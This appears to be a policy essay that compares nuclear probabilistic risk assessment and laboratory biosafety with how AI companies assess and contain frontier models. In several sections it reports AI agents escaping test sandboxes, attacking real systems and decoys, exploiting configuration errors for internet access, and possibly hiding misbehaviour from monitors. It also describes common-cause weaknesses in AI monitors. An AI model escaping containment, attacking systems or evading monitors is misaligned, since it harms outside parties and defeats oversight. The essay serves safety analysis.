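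That comparison drew heavy criticism, and the NRC asked a group led by the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. The group reported in 1978 that the method was sound and that regulators should use it more. It also found that the study had greatly understated the uncertainty in its results, and it could not tell whether the estimated risk was too high or too low. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary, which had prominently featured the comparison with other hazards.

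The study's other findings held up better. Engineers at the time worried most about a sudden break in the largest cooling pipe. Rasmussen's team found that small leaks could pose a greater risk because they were more likely, and that human error and common-cause failures were also major sources of risk. Two months after the NRC disowned the summary, a small leak and human error destroyed the reactor at Three Mile Island.

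Enough accidents have now happened to allow a crude check of the calculated rates. Siu and colleagues collected the figures for actual accidents and for the risk assessments of 61 American reactors. The row that counts Fukushima once is recalculated from their data.

| Basis | Core-damage accidents | Reactor-years | Rate per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| World, with Fukushima counted as three accidents | 6 | 15,400 | 1 in 2,570 |
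| World, with Fukushima counted as one | 4 | 15,400 | 1 in 3,850 |
| United States | 1 | 3,840 | 1 in 3,840 |
| Calculated for 61 US reactors | – | – | 1 in 250,000 to 1 in 10,000; median about 1 in 20,000 |

Accidents have been around five times as frequent as the median calculation of 1 in 20,000 reactor-years, or nearly eight times if Fukushima counts as three accidents. In the American record alone, Three Mile Island could have been bad luck, since the calculated rate gives about a 17 per cent chance of at least one accident in 3,840 reactor-years. The worldwide record is harder to explain as bad luck, because the same rate gives a chance below 1 per cent of four or more accidents in 15,400 reactor-years.

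Siu and colleagues reply that the world's reactors differ. The calculations describe American plants as they are now, after decades of improvements, so an accident at a Soviet reactor of a very different design is weak evidence about those plants. This is a fair point, but the NRC began the project specifically to answer critics who had raised the comparison after Fukushima.

A more basic weakness is that the total omits any accident sequence that analysts fail to list. The 1975 study covered fire only superficially. That same year a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama damaged the cables of many safety systems, and analysts then had to develop proper methods for assessing fire risk. Later a French study found that a reactor could be about as risky while shut down as at full power, a possibility that earlier assessments had largely ignored. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American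 advocacy group, complained in 2000 that the studies covered the core but left out the pools of used fuel, and that the NRC had set no minimum standards for the calculations. The NRC has since endorsed such standards, but core damage frequency still leaves out the pools.

The method has been most useful for finding weak points. A regulator can learn from it which problem to fix first, even though the total risk estimate may be wrong by a factor of five or more. Risk assessments in the 1970s and 1980s showed that a complete loss of electrical power was one of the more likely causes of core damage. In 1988, 23 years before Fukushima, the NRC began requiring plants to be able to cope with such a loss for a set time.

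### Shared causes in AI safeguards

AI companies have rough counterparts to the five levels. They train models to avoid harmful behaviour, monitor what the models do, confine them in sandboxes, shut them down when something goes wrong, and help affected outsiders. Anthropic has added layers since its 2026 incidents, but the layers may not be independent.

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes a clear common-cause failure. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters that stop Claude from helping with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test the model. About 50,000 people had access. A single setting, intended only for internal use, had turned off two supposedly separate layers of protection, the filters that prevent misuse and the logging that detects it. The logging would have revealed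 the problem.

Anthropic later used another Claude model to search the conversations, and its staff read the most worrying ones that were not part of deliberate safety testing. They found no clearly concerning misuse. The company had left the contractor platforms out of its first Risk Report, in February 2026, much as the Reactor Safety Study had neglected fire. It now thinks it is more likely to have similar problems it does not know about.

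Using one AI model to watch another creates a subtler shared cause of failure. Anthropic's monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 attack because it shared the model's mistake about the target, so a single mistake would have defeated both the model's own restraint and the monitor. If a company builds its monitors from the models they are supposed to watch, the share of failures with a common cause could be well above the tenth in the worked example, but nobody has published a reliable figure.

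### Risk assessment for frontier models

Several groups have tried to adapt the nuclear method to AI, most directly Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*. Their assessors work through a long list of a model's abilities, areas of knowledge and means of acting on the world, along with the parts of society it could affect. For each item, they ask what harm would become possible if it alone were as strong as it plausibly could be. They write out the chain of events from the model to the harm, using event trees and fault trees where these help, and record their assumptions.

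Assessors then rate the severity of the harm on six levels, from marginal to globally catastrophic, and its likelihood in broad bands of odds, because an exact probability for something that has never happened would give a false impression of precision. If they disagree, they compare reasons and keep the highest estimate they consider reasonable. A spreadsheet combines the results into a report card. Wisakanto and colleagues chose to cover many risks roughly instead of a few in detail, which makes sense given how badly omitted accident sequences have undermined reactor assessments. But the spreadsheet was still an early test version when they published it, and they had no record of past estimates to show how accurate it was.

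Misuse is easier to quantify than loss of control because criminals were attacking companies long before AI, which gives analysts a baseline they lack for loss of control. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) covers nine kinds of cyberattack, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) summarises the method behind it. Analysts break an attack into steps and estimate how often criminals succeed at each without AI. They use a model's scores on hacking tests to judge how much it would improve those odds, and then combine the steps. The least reliable part is converting a test score into a real-world success rate, which has to rely heavily on expert judgement.

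*A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) addresses that harder problem. It divides the risk into a misaligned motive, the capability to do harm and the ability to evade monitoring, and breaks these down into 13 aspects that developers can test. In a fault tree, the three would sit under an "AND" gate, since a lasting loss of control probably needs all of them. But simply multiplying their probabilities would be a mistake, because the three are likely to rise together. A model clever enough to do serious harm is probably also better at hiding it.

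### Safety cases without a threshold

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Regulators in several industries require one before they approve a system, and AI companies have begun to use the term. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) accuse the companies of misusing it. Heidy Khlaaf is a safety engineer, and both work at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry.

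In established industries, someone first decides how much risk is acceptable, and the safety case then has to show that the system stays below that threshold. Industrial safety systems, for example, have four grades, and the strictest allows a system to fail no more than once in every 10,000 times it is needed. Khlaaf and Myers West's main complaint is that Google DeepMind's safety framework, as it stood in early 2025, used safety cases to help set the threshold. A company that does this can adjust the threshold to fit its product. Other developers' claims, such as that a model will not "cause large-scale catastrophe", don't define a catastrophe or give an acceptable probability.

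They also object to who decides which risks are acceptable. Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found risk analysis, thought that in a democracy technical experts should calculate risks and the public's representatives should decide which to accept. The NRC's safety goals roughly follow this pattern, because a public body adopted them. No public body has set an equivalent for frontier models. California's SB 53 defines how much harm counts as a catastrophe, but not what probability of one is unacceptable.

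This matters for Hassabis's request for certification that is "proportionate with the risks as we see it". To make certification proportionate, someone has to measure the risk and decide how much is tolerable. If "we" means the developers, Khlaaf and Myers West would say that he has left the most important decision to the wrong people.

Later events have undercut part of their argument. Writing mainly about military uses of AI, they dismissed worries about models acting autonomously as speculative and said that safety analysis should stick to specific applications. A year later, agents broke into real companies during tests that involved no application. These incidents don't weaken the case for a threshold and, if anything, make it more urgent to decide how often such a break-in is acceptable.

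### What Anthropic's ratings mean

Anthropic has published an unusually detailed attempt to assess its own risks. Early versions of its safety policy defined levels of capability and the safeguards each would require, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Since February 2026 it has also published Risk Reports, which rate the chance of catastrophic harm in words. In August it raised its rating for harm from misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) from "very low" to "low".

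The reasoning behind the rating resembles an event tree. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, explains that Anthropic lists eight ways a misaligned model could cause a catastrophe, such as copying itself to outside computers or sabotaging safety research. The company separates misalignment it has already seen from severe kinds it might have missed. For each kind, it considers roughly how likely the misalignment is, how much harm it would do and how likely the company is to fail to stop it.

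For known misalignment, the answers are "high", "low" and "low". A reactor analyst would multiply the three answers, but words can't be multiplied. "Low" could mean 1 in 10 or 1 in 10,000, so two readers who each combined two "low" ratings could reach estimates that differ by a factor of a million. Anthropic may well be right that exact figures would mislead, but wide numerical bands, like those Wisakanto and colleagues use, would at least let readers see how far apart their estimates were.

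Much of the argument also depends on a single claim, that Anthropic's models are unlikely to be good at hiding what they do, which would make the lack of evidence for severe misalignment reassuring. If the claim is false, such misalignment could be more common than Anthropic believes and the monitors less likely to catch it. The argument would then have a common-cause failure, because one mistake would make two of the estimates too low.

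Anthropic said that its evidence probably still supported "very low" and that it had raised the rating because of uncertainty, according to The Next Web. The NRC's practice gives this approach some support. Suppose an analyst is 90 per cent sure that an accident rate lies between 1 in 1,000,000 and 1 in 10,000 per year. For the type of distribution that reactor analysts often use, the middle estimate is 1 in 100,000, but the average is 2.7 times higher because the worst possibilities pull it up. The NRC compares the average with its guidelines, so a plant can look riskier when analysts become less certain about it, even if their middle estimate hasn't changed.

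Anthropic's February report also covered the risk from models that automate AI research, and cited a survey about how people used its models. METR's outside review, *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, the framing of its questions and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

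### Can a model have a failure rate?

The most serious objection to applying these methods to AI is that a reactor consists of parts with known physics and measured failure rates, and a frontier model does not. Wisakanto and colleagues concede that nobody can yet divide a neural network into components and combine their failure rates. They compare modelling an AI system to modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running.

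Testing also reveals less about an AI model than about a reactor part. If an expert's initial view of a model is given the same weight as 1 failure in 100 trials, and the model then passes 400 tests without a failure, a standard statistical update lowers the estimated failure rate from 1 in 100 to 1 in 500. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) recommends methods of this kind for combining expert judgement with scarce data. But the update is valid only if the model behaves the same way in use as in the tests. A pump does, but a model may recognise a test and behave better, or, like Mythos 5, treat the real internet as a simulation and behave worse.

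Agents also look for gaps, which makes a failure rate per attempt misleading. If a sandbox stops 99.9 per cent of escape attempts and 1,200 agents each make one independent attempt, the chance that at least one gets out is 1 − 0.999^1,200, or about 70 per cent. About that many agents were exchanging messages in OpenAI's tests. With real agents the chance can be higher, because they can try again and tell one another what worked.

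Defenders of the method can answer that the first reactor analysts were also short of data. In 1975 American power reactors had only a few hundred reactor-years of experience, and Rasmussen's team had to guess at some of the most important numbers. The Lewis group was right that the uncertainty was larger than the team had admitted, but the team correctly pointed to small leaks, human error and shared causes. According to Siu and colleagues, later statistics showed that some early estimates were too pessimistic, since initiating events happened less often than experts had judged.

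This answer works for finding weak points, but much less well for the final risk estimate. Rasmussen's team lacked data on meltdowns, but it had failure rates for pumps, valves and switches, some of them from other industries, and it knew how those parts fitted together. No AI company has comparable knowledge of the inside of a model. Even with careful arithmetic, a claim that a frontier model will cause a catastrophe less than once in 10,000 years would not deserve much trust at present.

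AI developers have an advantage over reactor engineers because they can easily repeat a test. Engineers can't melt down a thousand reactor cores to measure how often the containment building holds, but Anthropic's first search of its test runs found about one attack on a real system per 47,000 runs. The search missed one case, so the true rate is slightly higher, and the figure applies only to the models and sandboxes of that period. Newer models did better in Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, so a rate measured on one model may be badly out of date for the next.

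The sandbox is a better place to start. It consists of ordinary parts, such as network rules, passwords, alarms and people on call, and a company can test how often each one fails. The company can also draw a fault tree for an escape and check whether one wrong setting would both open the connection and silence the alarm. Many of those parts stay in place when a new model arrives, so their failure rates would remain useful longer than the model's.

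## Containment in biology laboratories and isolated testing of AI

A sandbox is a form of containment, which means using physical, technical and procedural barriers to keep something dangerous inside a defined space. Biologists have graded containment by risk since the 1970s, so a laboratory that studies harmless bacteria does not need the precautions of one that studies Ebola. AI companies began copying the grades in 2023. They copied much less of the oversight that accompanies the grades, which requires someone other than the scientist to approve a risky experiment before it starts.

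### The four biosafety levels

A biosafety level is one of four grades of laboratory precaution, matched to the danger of the organism handled. Each level adds precautions to those of the level below. The standard American description of the levels is *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories*, a federal manual from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the National Institutes of Health (NIH).

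| Level | Typical organism | Main precautions added |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A harmless laboratory strain of *E. coli* | Work on an open bench, with hand-washing and no food or drink |
| 2 | Salmonella | Restricted access; a safety cabinet for work that could splash or create a mist; equipment for sterilising waste |
| 3 | The tuberculosis bacterium | All work with live organisms in a cabinet; two sets of self-closing doors; air that flows only inwards |
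| 4 | Ebola virus | Full-body suits with their own air supply, or sealed cabinets with built-in gloves; a chemical shower on the way out; filtered exhaust air; treatment of all liquid waste |

A safety cabinet is a workbench with a partly open front. A fan draws air in through the opening, away from the worker's face, and a fine filter cleans the air before it leaves. In a level 3 laboratory, fans keep the whole room at lower pressure than the corridor, so air leaks in rather than out when someone opens a door. A level 4 suit instead has higher pressure inside than outside, so a tear blows air away from the worker.

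A scientist choosing a level starts with the organism's risk group, which depends on how ill it makes a healthy adult and whether a vaccine or treatment exists. The planned work can then raise or lower the level. Under American guidance, a laboratory can test patients' swabs for the Covid-19 virus at level 2 but needs level 3 to grow the virus, because that produces far more of it. A close relative of a level 4 pathogen stays at level 4 until there is enough evidence that a lower level is safe.

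In the United States, scientists often can't choose the containment level alone. Any institution that takes NIH money for research on recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different sources, must have an institutional biosafety committee. The committee must have at least five members, including at least two with no other connection to the institution. It checks the proposed containment level, the facilities and staff training. Riskier experiments cannot begin until the committee approves them, and a few also need approval from NIH. Separately, the federal government registers and inspects laboratories that hold any of several dozen especially dangerous pathogens and toxins.

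### Asilomar and the first guidelines

In July 1974 a group of American scientists led by the biochemist Paul Berg publicly asked researchers to postpone some recombinant DNA experiments, although no accident had happened. Berg had planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into *E. coli*. Because *E. coli* lives in the human gut, colleagues feared that the altered bacteria might spread cancer.

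About 150 people, mostly scientists, met the following February at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed that most of the work could resume if containment matched the estimated risk, and that a few experiments were too dangerous to attempt yet. They also recommended biological containment, using microbes too weak to survive outside the laboratory.

NIH turned these recommendations into guidelines in June 1976, with four levels of physical containment and a committee at each institution. The scientists' voluntary pause became a set of rules within two years largely because NIH funded much of the research and could withhold its money. Critics objected that scientists had written the rules for their own work, and in 1978 NIH required the committees to include outsiders. Over the next few years, NIH relaxed many of the rules because the experiments proved less dangerous than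 people had feared.

### SARS in Beijing, 2004

The worldwide SARS epidemic ended in July 2003. In March 2004, a postgraduate student at the National Institute of Virology in Beijing fell ill with SARS and travelled by train between Beijing and her home province of Anhui. Her mother, who looked after her, caught the disease and died. A nurse who treated the student in Beijing also caught it and infected five more people. In April, a second researcher at the institute fell ill, bringing the total to nine cases.

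The authorities announced the outbreak only on 22 April, four weeks after the student's first symptoms. They then put about 1,000 people under observation, and the disease spread no further. Blood tests later suggested that two other people at the institute had been infected in February without anyone noticing.

Neither of the two researchers who fell ill was known to have worked with live SARS virus. Chinese investigators concluded that staff had taken virus out of the high-containment laboratory and used it in an ordinary one because they believed a chemical treatment had killed it. The staff had not properly checked that the treatment worked. A World Health Organization team could not trace the infections to a single error but had serious concerns about how the institute handled and stored the virus. The head of the Chinese disease control agency, which ran the institute, resigned.

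### Foot-and-mouth disease at Pirbright, 2007

On 3 August 2007 British vets confirmed foot-and-mouth disease on a farm in Surrey, a few miles from the laboratories at Pirbright. The disease rarely affects people but spreads quickly among cattle, sheep and pigs. The strain dated from an epidemic in 1967 and survived only in laboratories. Two organisations at Pirbright were using it, the publicly funded Institute for Animal Health and the vaccine maker Merial. Both had licences for the strictest level of animal containment.

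The Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, and a panel led by the microbiologist Brian Spratt both investigated. They could not prove how the virus got out, but they identified a likely route. Merial's vaccine production sent large volumes of waste water, probably containing live virus, through a drain to a final treatment tank. The drain was old and leaky, with tree roots in the pipes and unsealed manholes. Heavy rain in July probably brought the virus to the surface, and builders' lorries then carried contaminated mud past the farm. The institute, Merial and the government had known for years that the pipes needed replacing but had not funded the work.

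The virus reached eight farms and cost the government and the livestock industry about £150 million. The government lifted its restrictions on 8 September, and vets found another infected farm four days later.

The Beijing scientists moved the virus to a less secure room because they thought it was dead, and the Pirbright virus leaked on its way to the tank that was supposed to kill it. Neither escape involved a torn suit or a failed air filter. AI sandboxes have similar weak points wherever something legitimately passes in or out, such as a software library that agents may download from or a service that several tests share. AI developers would also make much the same mistake as the Beijing scientists if they gave a model more freedom because they believed its safety training had worked, without testing whether it had.

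### How often containment fails

Good figures on laboratory escapes are scarce because nobody collects reports worldwide. A 2024 review in *The Lancet Microbe*, led by Stuart Blacksell, found published accounts of 309 laboratory-acquired infections and 16 escapes between 2000 and 2021. The real numbers must be higher, since many laboratories have little reason to publish their accidents.

American laboratories must report accidents with the most dangerous pathogens, so their record is more complete. CDC staff counted 639 reported releases from 2004 to 2010, including spills inside a laboratory. Eleven workers became infected, and none of them died or infected anyone else.

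The epidemiologists Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby used part of this record in 2014 to estimate the infection rate for level 3 laboratories. They counted four infections in at most 2,044 laboratory-years, or at least one infection per 500 laboratory-years. At that rate, a country with 100 such laboratories would have about an 18 per cent chance of at least one infection each year. They estimated that a worker infected with a highly contagious new flu strain would have a 5 to 60 per cent chance of starting a widespread outbreak.

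The virologist Ron Fouchier, who had created such a strain, replied that his laboratory would cause a pandemic less than once in a billion years. He reached this figure by multiplying the benefits of many separate precautions, which greatly underestimates the risk if the precautions share a weakness. After fifty years of graded containment, experts still disagree widely about how well it works in the most dangerous cases.

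### Testing models offline

If developers first tested new models offline, as Hassabis suggested, an agent couldn't attack a stranger's server, publish malicious software or send its own weights to an outside computer. Anthropic's 2026 incidents could not have happened in an offline test.

Full disconnection is difficult, however, when a model runs on thousands of chips in a data centre that many teams share. Most developers rely on software to block the connection, and software has flaws. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI removed shared services that could be vulnerable and arranged its network controls so that breaking into one test or supporting service would not be enough to reach the internet, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

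OpenAI wrote that the security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet, and then had to check each kind of work before restarting it. It also paused one type of training for two weeks on the models it was preparing for release. The new monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the models it monitors.

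Offline testing also leaves out much of the work agents are meant to do. Customers want agents that can search current websites, send emails and deal with people who may be trying to trick them. Testers can build copies of websites and simulate the people, but the copies go out of date and contain only the traps the testers thought of. Anthropic's models have mistaken the real internet for a simulation, and that mistake could become more common if developers train and test agents mostly in simulations.

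Simulations can still reveal dangerous tendencies. OpenAI built a test based on the Hugging Face break-in, with decoy targets, to see whether a model given a very hard hacking task would attack the surrounding security systems instead. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, with its normal safeguards switched off, went after the decoys in 56 per cent of tests. Astra, a newer and more capable model, never did. This is good evidence that training improved the model's behaviour, but not proof that Astra would behave the same way against a real target.

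By November OpenAI was doing roughly what Hassabis had suggested. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divides a model's life into research, use by employees and release to the public. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, the company trains models without live internet access during research and has teams of its own models look for ways out of that isolation. A model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage, where employees can use it with access to the internet and company systems.

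OpenAI does not rely on the sandbox alone. From 20 September to 1 October it paused training and testing of its most capable models because monitors caught a research model that had exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. If a research model reaches the internet now, the system automatically pauses the work and alerts security staff. A separate system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, and the output also stops if that system fails. Similarly, electromagnets in many reactors hold the control rods above the core and release them if the power fails.

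EconoTimes also reported in November that California had sued OpenAI over at least 80 incidents in which its agents escaped from test environments. The state wants a court to order better safeguards. If the count is right, escapes from AI test environments have been far more common than known escapes from high-containment laboratories, although most of the AI escapes probably did little harm.

### Anthropic's safety levels

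Anthropic published the first graded system for frontier models in September 2023, loosely modelled on biosafety levels. AI Safety Level 1 covered systems that posed no real risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program. Level 2 covered the chatbots of the time, and level 3 covered models that could substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse or had some ability to act on their own. Anthropic left level 4 for later. GovAI explains that Anthropic promised to pause development if it could not put the next level's safeguards in place in time.

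The levels first described both the models and the safeguards. In October 2024 Anthropic separated the two, so that a "capability threshold" described what a model could do and a safety level described the precautions. This brought the system closer to the one used in biology, where an organism has a risk group and a laboratory has a biosafety level. In March 2025 Anthropic dropped its commitment to define the tests for each new level in advance, because dangerous abilities did not emerge in distinct groups.

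In February 2026 Anthropic gave up fixed levels for future models. The current version of its policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), says that a specific list of controls had proved "overly rigid". The policy now names four kinds of dangerous capability, such as helping people with basic scientific training to make chemical or biological weapons. For each, it recommends that any developer make a strong argument that its models won't cause a catastrophe. Anthropic still uses the old levels to describe safeguards it already has.

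Anthropic also narrowed its promise to pause. It now commits to delaying a highly capable model if it has a clear lead over its competitors, or if it has strong evidence that all of them have good safeguards and its own are worse. It says it would strongly consider a pause in other cases. It argues that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful ones will set the pace. Biosafety rules mostly avoid this problem because a laboratory that delays an Ebola experiment doesn't usually make a careless laboratory more influential. Anthropic's argument has some force, but any company that wants to keep going can use it.

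### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two grades, High and Critical, for three kinds of ability: biology and chemistry, hacking, and improving AI itself. A model rated High needs strong safeguards before release. A model rated Critical needs them during development as well, because a model can be dangerous before any customer uses it. In hacking, Critical means roughly that a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help.

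Under the framework, OpenAI would halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI decided that Astra might be Critical in hacking. It then paused its largest training run until 28 August, while continuing smaller-scale work under stricter controls. On 1 September it confirmed the Critical rating, its first ever, and said that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release.

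A strict reading of the rule would have required OpenAI to halt completely while it worked out the safeguards. The company can reply that it had not yet confirmed the rating and that it did slow down at considerable cost. But Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was also rewriting the framework at the time. A biosafety committee would not normally let a laboratory revise the requirements for level 4 while a possible level 4 virus was growing there.

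EconoTimes reported that by November both GPT-6.2 Astra and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol had Critical ratings for hacking and High ratings for biology and chemistry. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* applies to models covered by the EU's AI Act and may define catastrophic risk differently.

Google DeepMind, Hassabis's company, has a similar system. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* sets Critical Capability Levels, the points at which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards. In April 2026 the company added Tracked Capability Levels, which trigger an assessment and proportionate safeguards earlier, once a risk becomes significant. It also adopted a stricter security standard for misuse risks, with added protection against insiders and well-funded criminal groups, according to the analysis *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*.

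Google DeepMind (2025) says the framework addresses risks in proportion to their severity, which is close to what Hassabis asked of regulators in Dublin. The company itself decides whether a risk is acceptable. Biologists agree on what a level 3 laboratory is, even when they disagree about whether an experiment belongs at level 2 or level 3. OpenAI and Google DeepMind define "Critical" separately in their own documents, so an outsider can't use the label to compare the two companies' models.

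These frameworks began as voluntary policies. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), who assessed twelve companies' frameworks against risk management principles from other high-risk industries, note that new legislation increasingly relies on such frameworks to hold companies to account. A vague framework therefore weakens the law as well as the company's own promises.

### How a model differs from a pathogen

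A virus escapes from a laboratory when a person makes a mistake or equipment wears out, so an inspector who checks the seals, filters and pipes has covered much of the danger. Inspection is not enough for an AI sandbox, because an agent may look for a way out. Testers also have to attack the sandbox from the inside, as OpenAI's teams of models now do.

A model is also easier to copy than a virus. Someone who steals its weights can send them across the world and make as many perfect copies as they like. But a stolen copy does nothing until somebody runs it on powerful computers, whereas a virus multiplies on its own in the people it infects. A company can also switch off a model that customers use through its servers, which nobody can do with a virus. Containment is no longer possible once a developer publishes the weights, though, because it can't take back the copies people download.

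The most important difference may be that a laboratory intends to keep a dangerous pathogen inside permanently, while an AI company intends to release its model, often within months. Genetically modified crops are a better comparison here, because their developers also start in containment and aim for release. The European Union's 2001 directive on releasing modified organisms follows a "step by step" principle. A developer may gradually loosen containment and enlarge a trial, but only if the results of earlier steps show that the next one is safe.

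Offline testing makes more sense as the first of those steps than as permanent containment. A company could test a model with no connection, then with access to a few approved websites, then with a small group of users, and stop if the results were bad. Each step would allow some of the realistic testing that a sealed sandbox rules out. The company must be able to return to an earlier step, so this approach suits a model on its own servers much better than one that anyone can download.

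### Which biosafety practices carry over

Grading by hazard also applies to AI if developers allow for how little they know about a new model. Biologists can usually look up an organism's history of infecting people, but AI developers have to discover a model's abilities by testing it, and the tests are becoming harder to interpret. Anthropic (2026) wrote in February that confidently ruling out that its newest model had crossed a threshold for automating AI research was increasingly difficult and took more subjective judgement than the company would like.

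Biologists deal with a similar uncertainty by keeping close relatives of the worst pathogens at the highest containment level until the evidence supports a lower one. Hassabis's suggestion applies the same default to AI, since a model would start offline and be connected only when the evidence supports it. Biologists also grade the work as well as the organism, which is useful for AI because a model taking a hacking test with its filters off needs a much stronger sandbox than the same model summarising documents. OpenAI does a version of this by applying its strictest research security to all hacking-related work as well as to Astra.

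Fixed lists of precautions carry over less well to AI. Laboratories can use the same kind of air filter for decades, but a safeguard that works on one model may fail on the next. Anthropic had reason to find its lists too rigid, but they were easier to check than the arguments that replaced them. An inspector can check in an afternoon whether a laboratory has two sets of doors, while two experts can disagree for months about whether an argument is strong. Anthropic concedes that companies may differ greatly in what they consider good risk assessment. A sensible compromise would be to keep fixed lists for the sandbox, whose parts change slowly, and use arguments for the model.

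Requiring approval before work begins should carry over from biology to AI almost unchanged. It doesn't depend on models resembling microbes, and it can catch mistakes while they are still easy to correct. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that companies should have to document safety before they continue any frontier training run that rewards a model for completing tasks, though it acknowledges that such documents will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. Anthropic's Risk Reports come out every three to six months, so the company can start using a model internally between reports and explain the decision afterwards.

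AI companies have copied independent committees less than any other biosafety practice. At OpenAI, an internal group of senior staff recommends safeguards, leaders can reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees them. At Anthropic, the chief executive and another senior employee decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. The board and an independent trust must also approve if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that competitors already pose.

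Anthropic must get outside review only when the trust asks for it, or when a report covers a model that could automate AI research and the public version of the report leaves out important information. The reviewers must have no financial interest in the company. They can publish their criticisms but, unlike a biosafety committee, can't stop the work.

Biosafety committees are an imperfect model because most of their members usually work for the institution whose experiments they judge, and colleagues may be reluctant to refuse one another. Government oversight can have the same weakness. At Pirbright, the department that licensed and inspected the laboratories also paid for much of their work. A review led by Bill Callaghan, a former head of the Health and Safety Commission, recommended giving the inspections to a separate regulator.

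The American committees also get much of their authority from NIH, which can cut off an institution's research funding. Frontier AI companies get their money from investors and customers, so a committee with similar powers over them would need legal authority or a company willing to give outsiders a veto.

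## Nuclear and biosafety specialists already working with AI companies

AI companies already hire and consult nuclear physicists and virologists. Nearly all of them work on misuse, checking whether a model would help someone build a weapon. Very few seem to have worked on preventing accidents at reactors or high-containment laboratories, although that experience is the most relevant to Hassabis's warning.

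David Robinson asked for that experience more directly eleven days before the Dublin summit. He had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team and resigned with an essay in *The Atlantic* that urged AI companies to learn from nuclear power plants. *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* (Chen, 2026) quotes him as wanting "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning". "AI companies don't know how – but other people do," he wrote, as quoted in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026).

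### The nuclear agency's work on Claude

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) is the part of the US Energy Department that maintains the country's nuclear weapons and tries to stop others from acquiring them. A separate agency, the NRC, regulates power stations. In April 2024, NNSA staff began trying to get dangerous information out of Claude 3 Sonnet, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). They worked in a top-secret computing environment, which Anthropic believed was a first for a frontier model. An AI company would struggle to do this alone, because staff without security clearance can't tell whether a model's answer gives away a secret.

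After about a year of these tests, the NNSA and Anthropic built a classifier, an AI system that sorts conversations into harmful and harmless ones, much as a spam filter sorts email. The NNSA wrote a list of signs that distinguish questions about making weapons from questions about nuclear energy, medicine or policy, and left out anything too secret to share. Anthropic then turned the list into the classifier. They announced it on 21 August 2025, and Axios covered it that day in *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025).

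Testing the classifier was awkward because Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations and the NNSA had to protect its secrets. Anthropic therefore used example questions from the NNSA to generate artificial ones, more than 300 according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. The agency checked whether the classifier had labelled them correctly, Anthropic made adjustments, and they repeated the process.

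The classifier caught 94.8 per cent of the dangerous questions and flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, 96.2 per cent of its labels were correct. For all three figures to be true, about 73 per cent of the test questions must have been dangerous, which would be roughly 220 dangerous and 80 harmless questions in a test of 300. A classifier could raise no false alarms on 80 harmless questions and still have an underlying false-alarm rate of up to about 4 per cent.

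Even a low false-alarm rate matters because almost everyone who asks about nuclear physics has an innocent reason. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100,000 conversations touch on nuclear topics and 10 of them are dangerous. A classifier that catches 95 per cent of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest would flag about 1,000 harmless conversations and 9 or 10 dangerous ones, so a person checking the flags would find about one dangerous conversation in every hundred.

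The classifier did raise false alarms once it was running on part of Claude's traffic. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, it flagged people who were only discussing those events. A second tool, which looks at many flagged conversations together, correctly classed these as harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own testers, who were asking dangerous questions without knowing it was there. Anthropic gave no false-alarm rate for real conversations.

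Heidy Khlaaf, the safety engineer who criticised AI companies' safety cases, called Anthropic's promise that Claude won't help build a nuclear weapon "security theater" in remarks published by the AI Now Institute. She argues that a model can draw only on its training data, so the classifier is pointless if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets. That is a good reason not to credit the classifier with protecting secrets. But a model might assemble published physics into advice that a would-be bomb-maker couldn't produce alone. The NNSA's tests could have shown how likely that is, but neither the agency nor Anthropic has published detailed findings.

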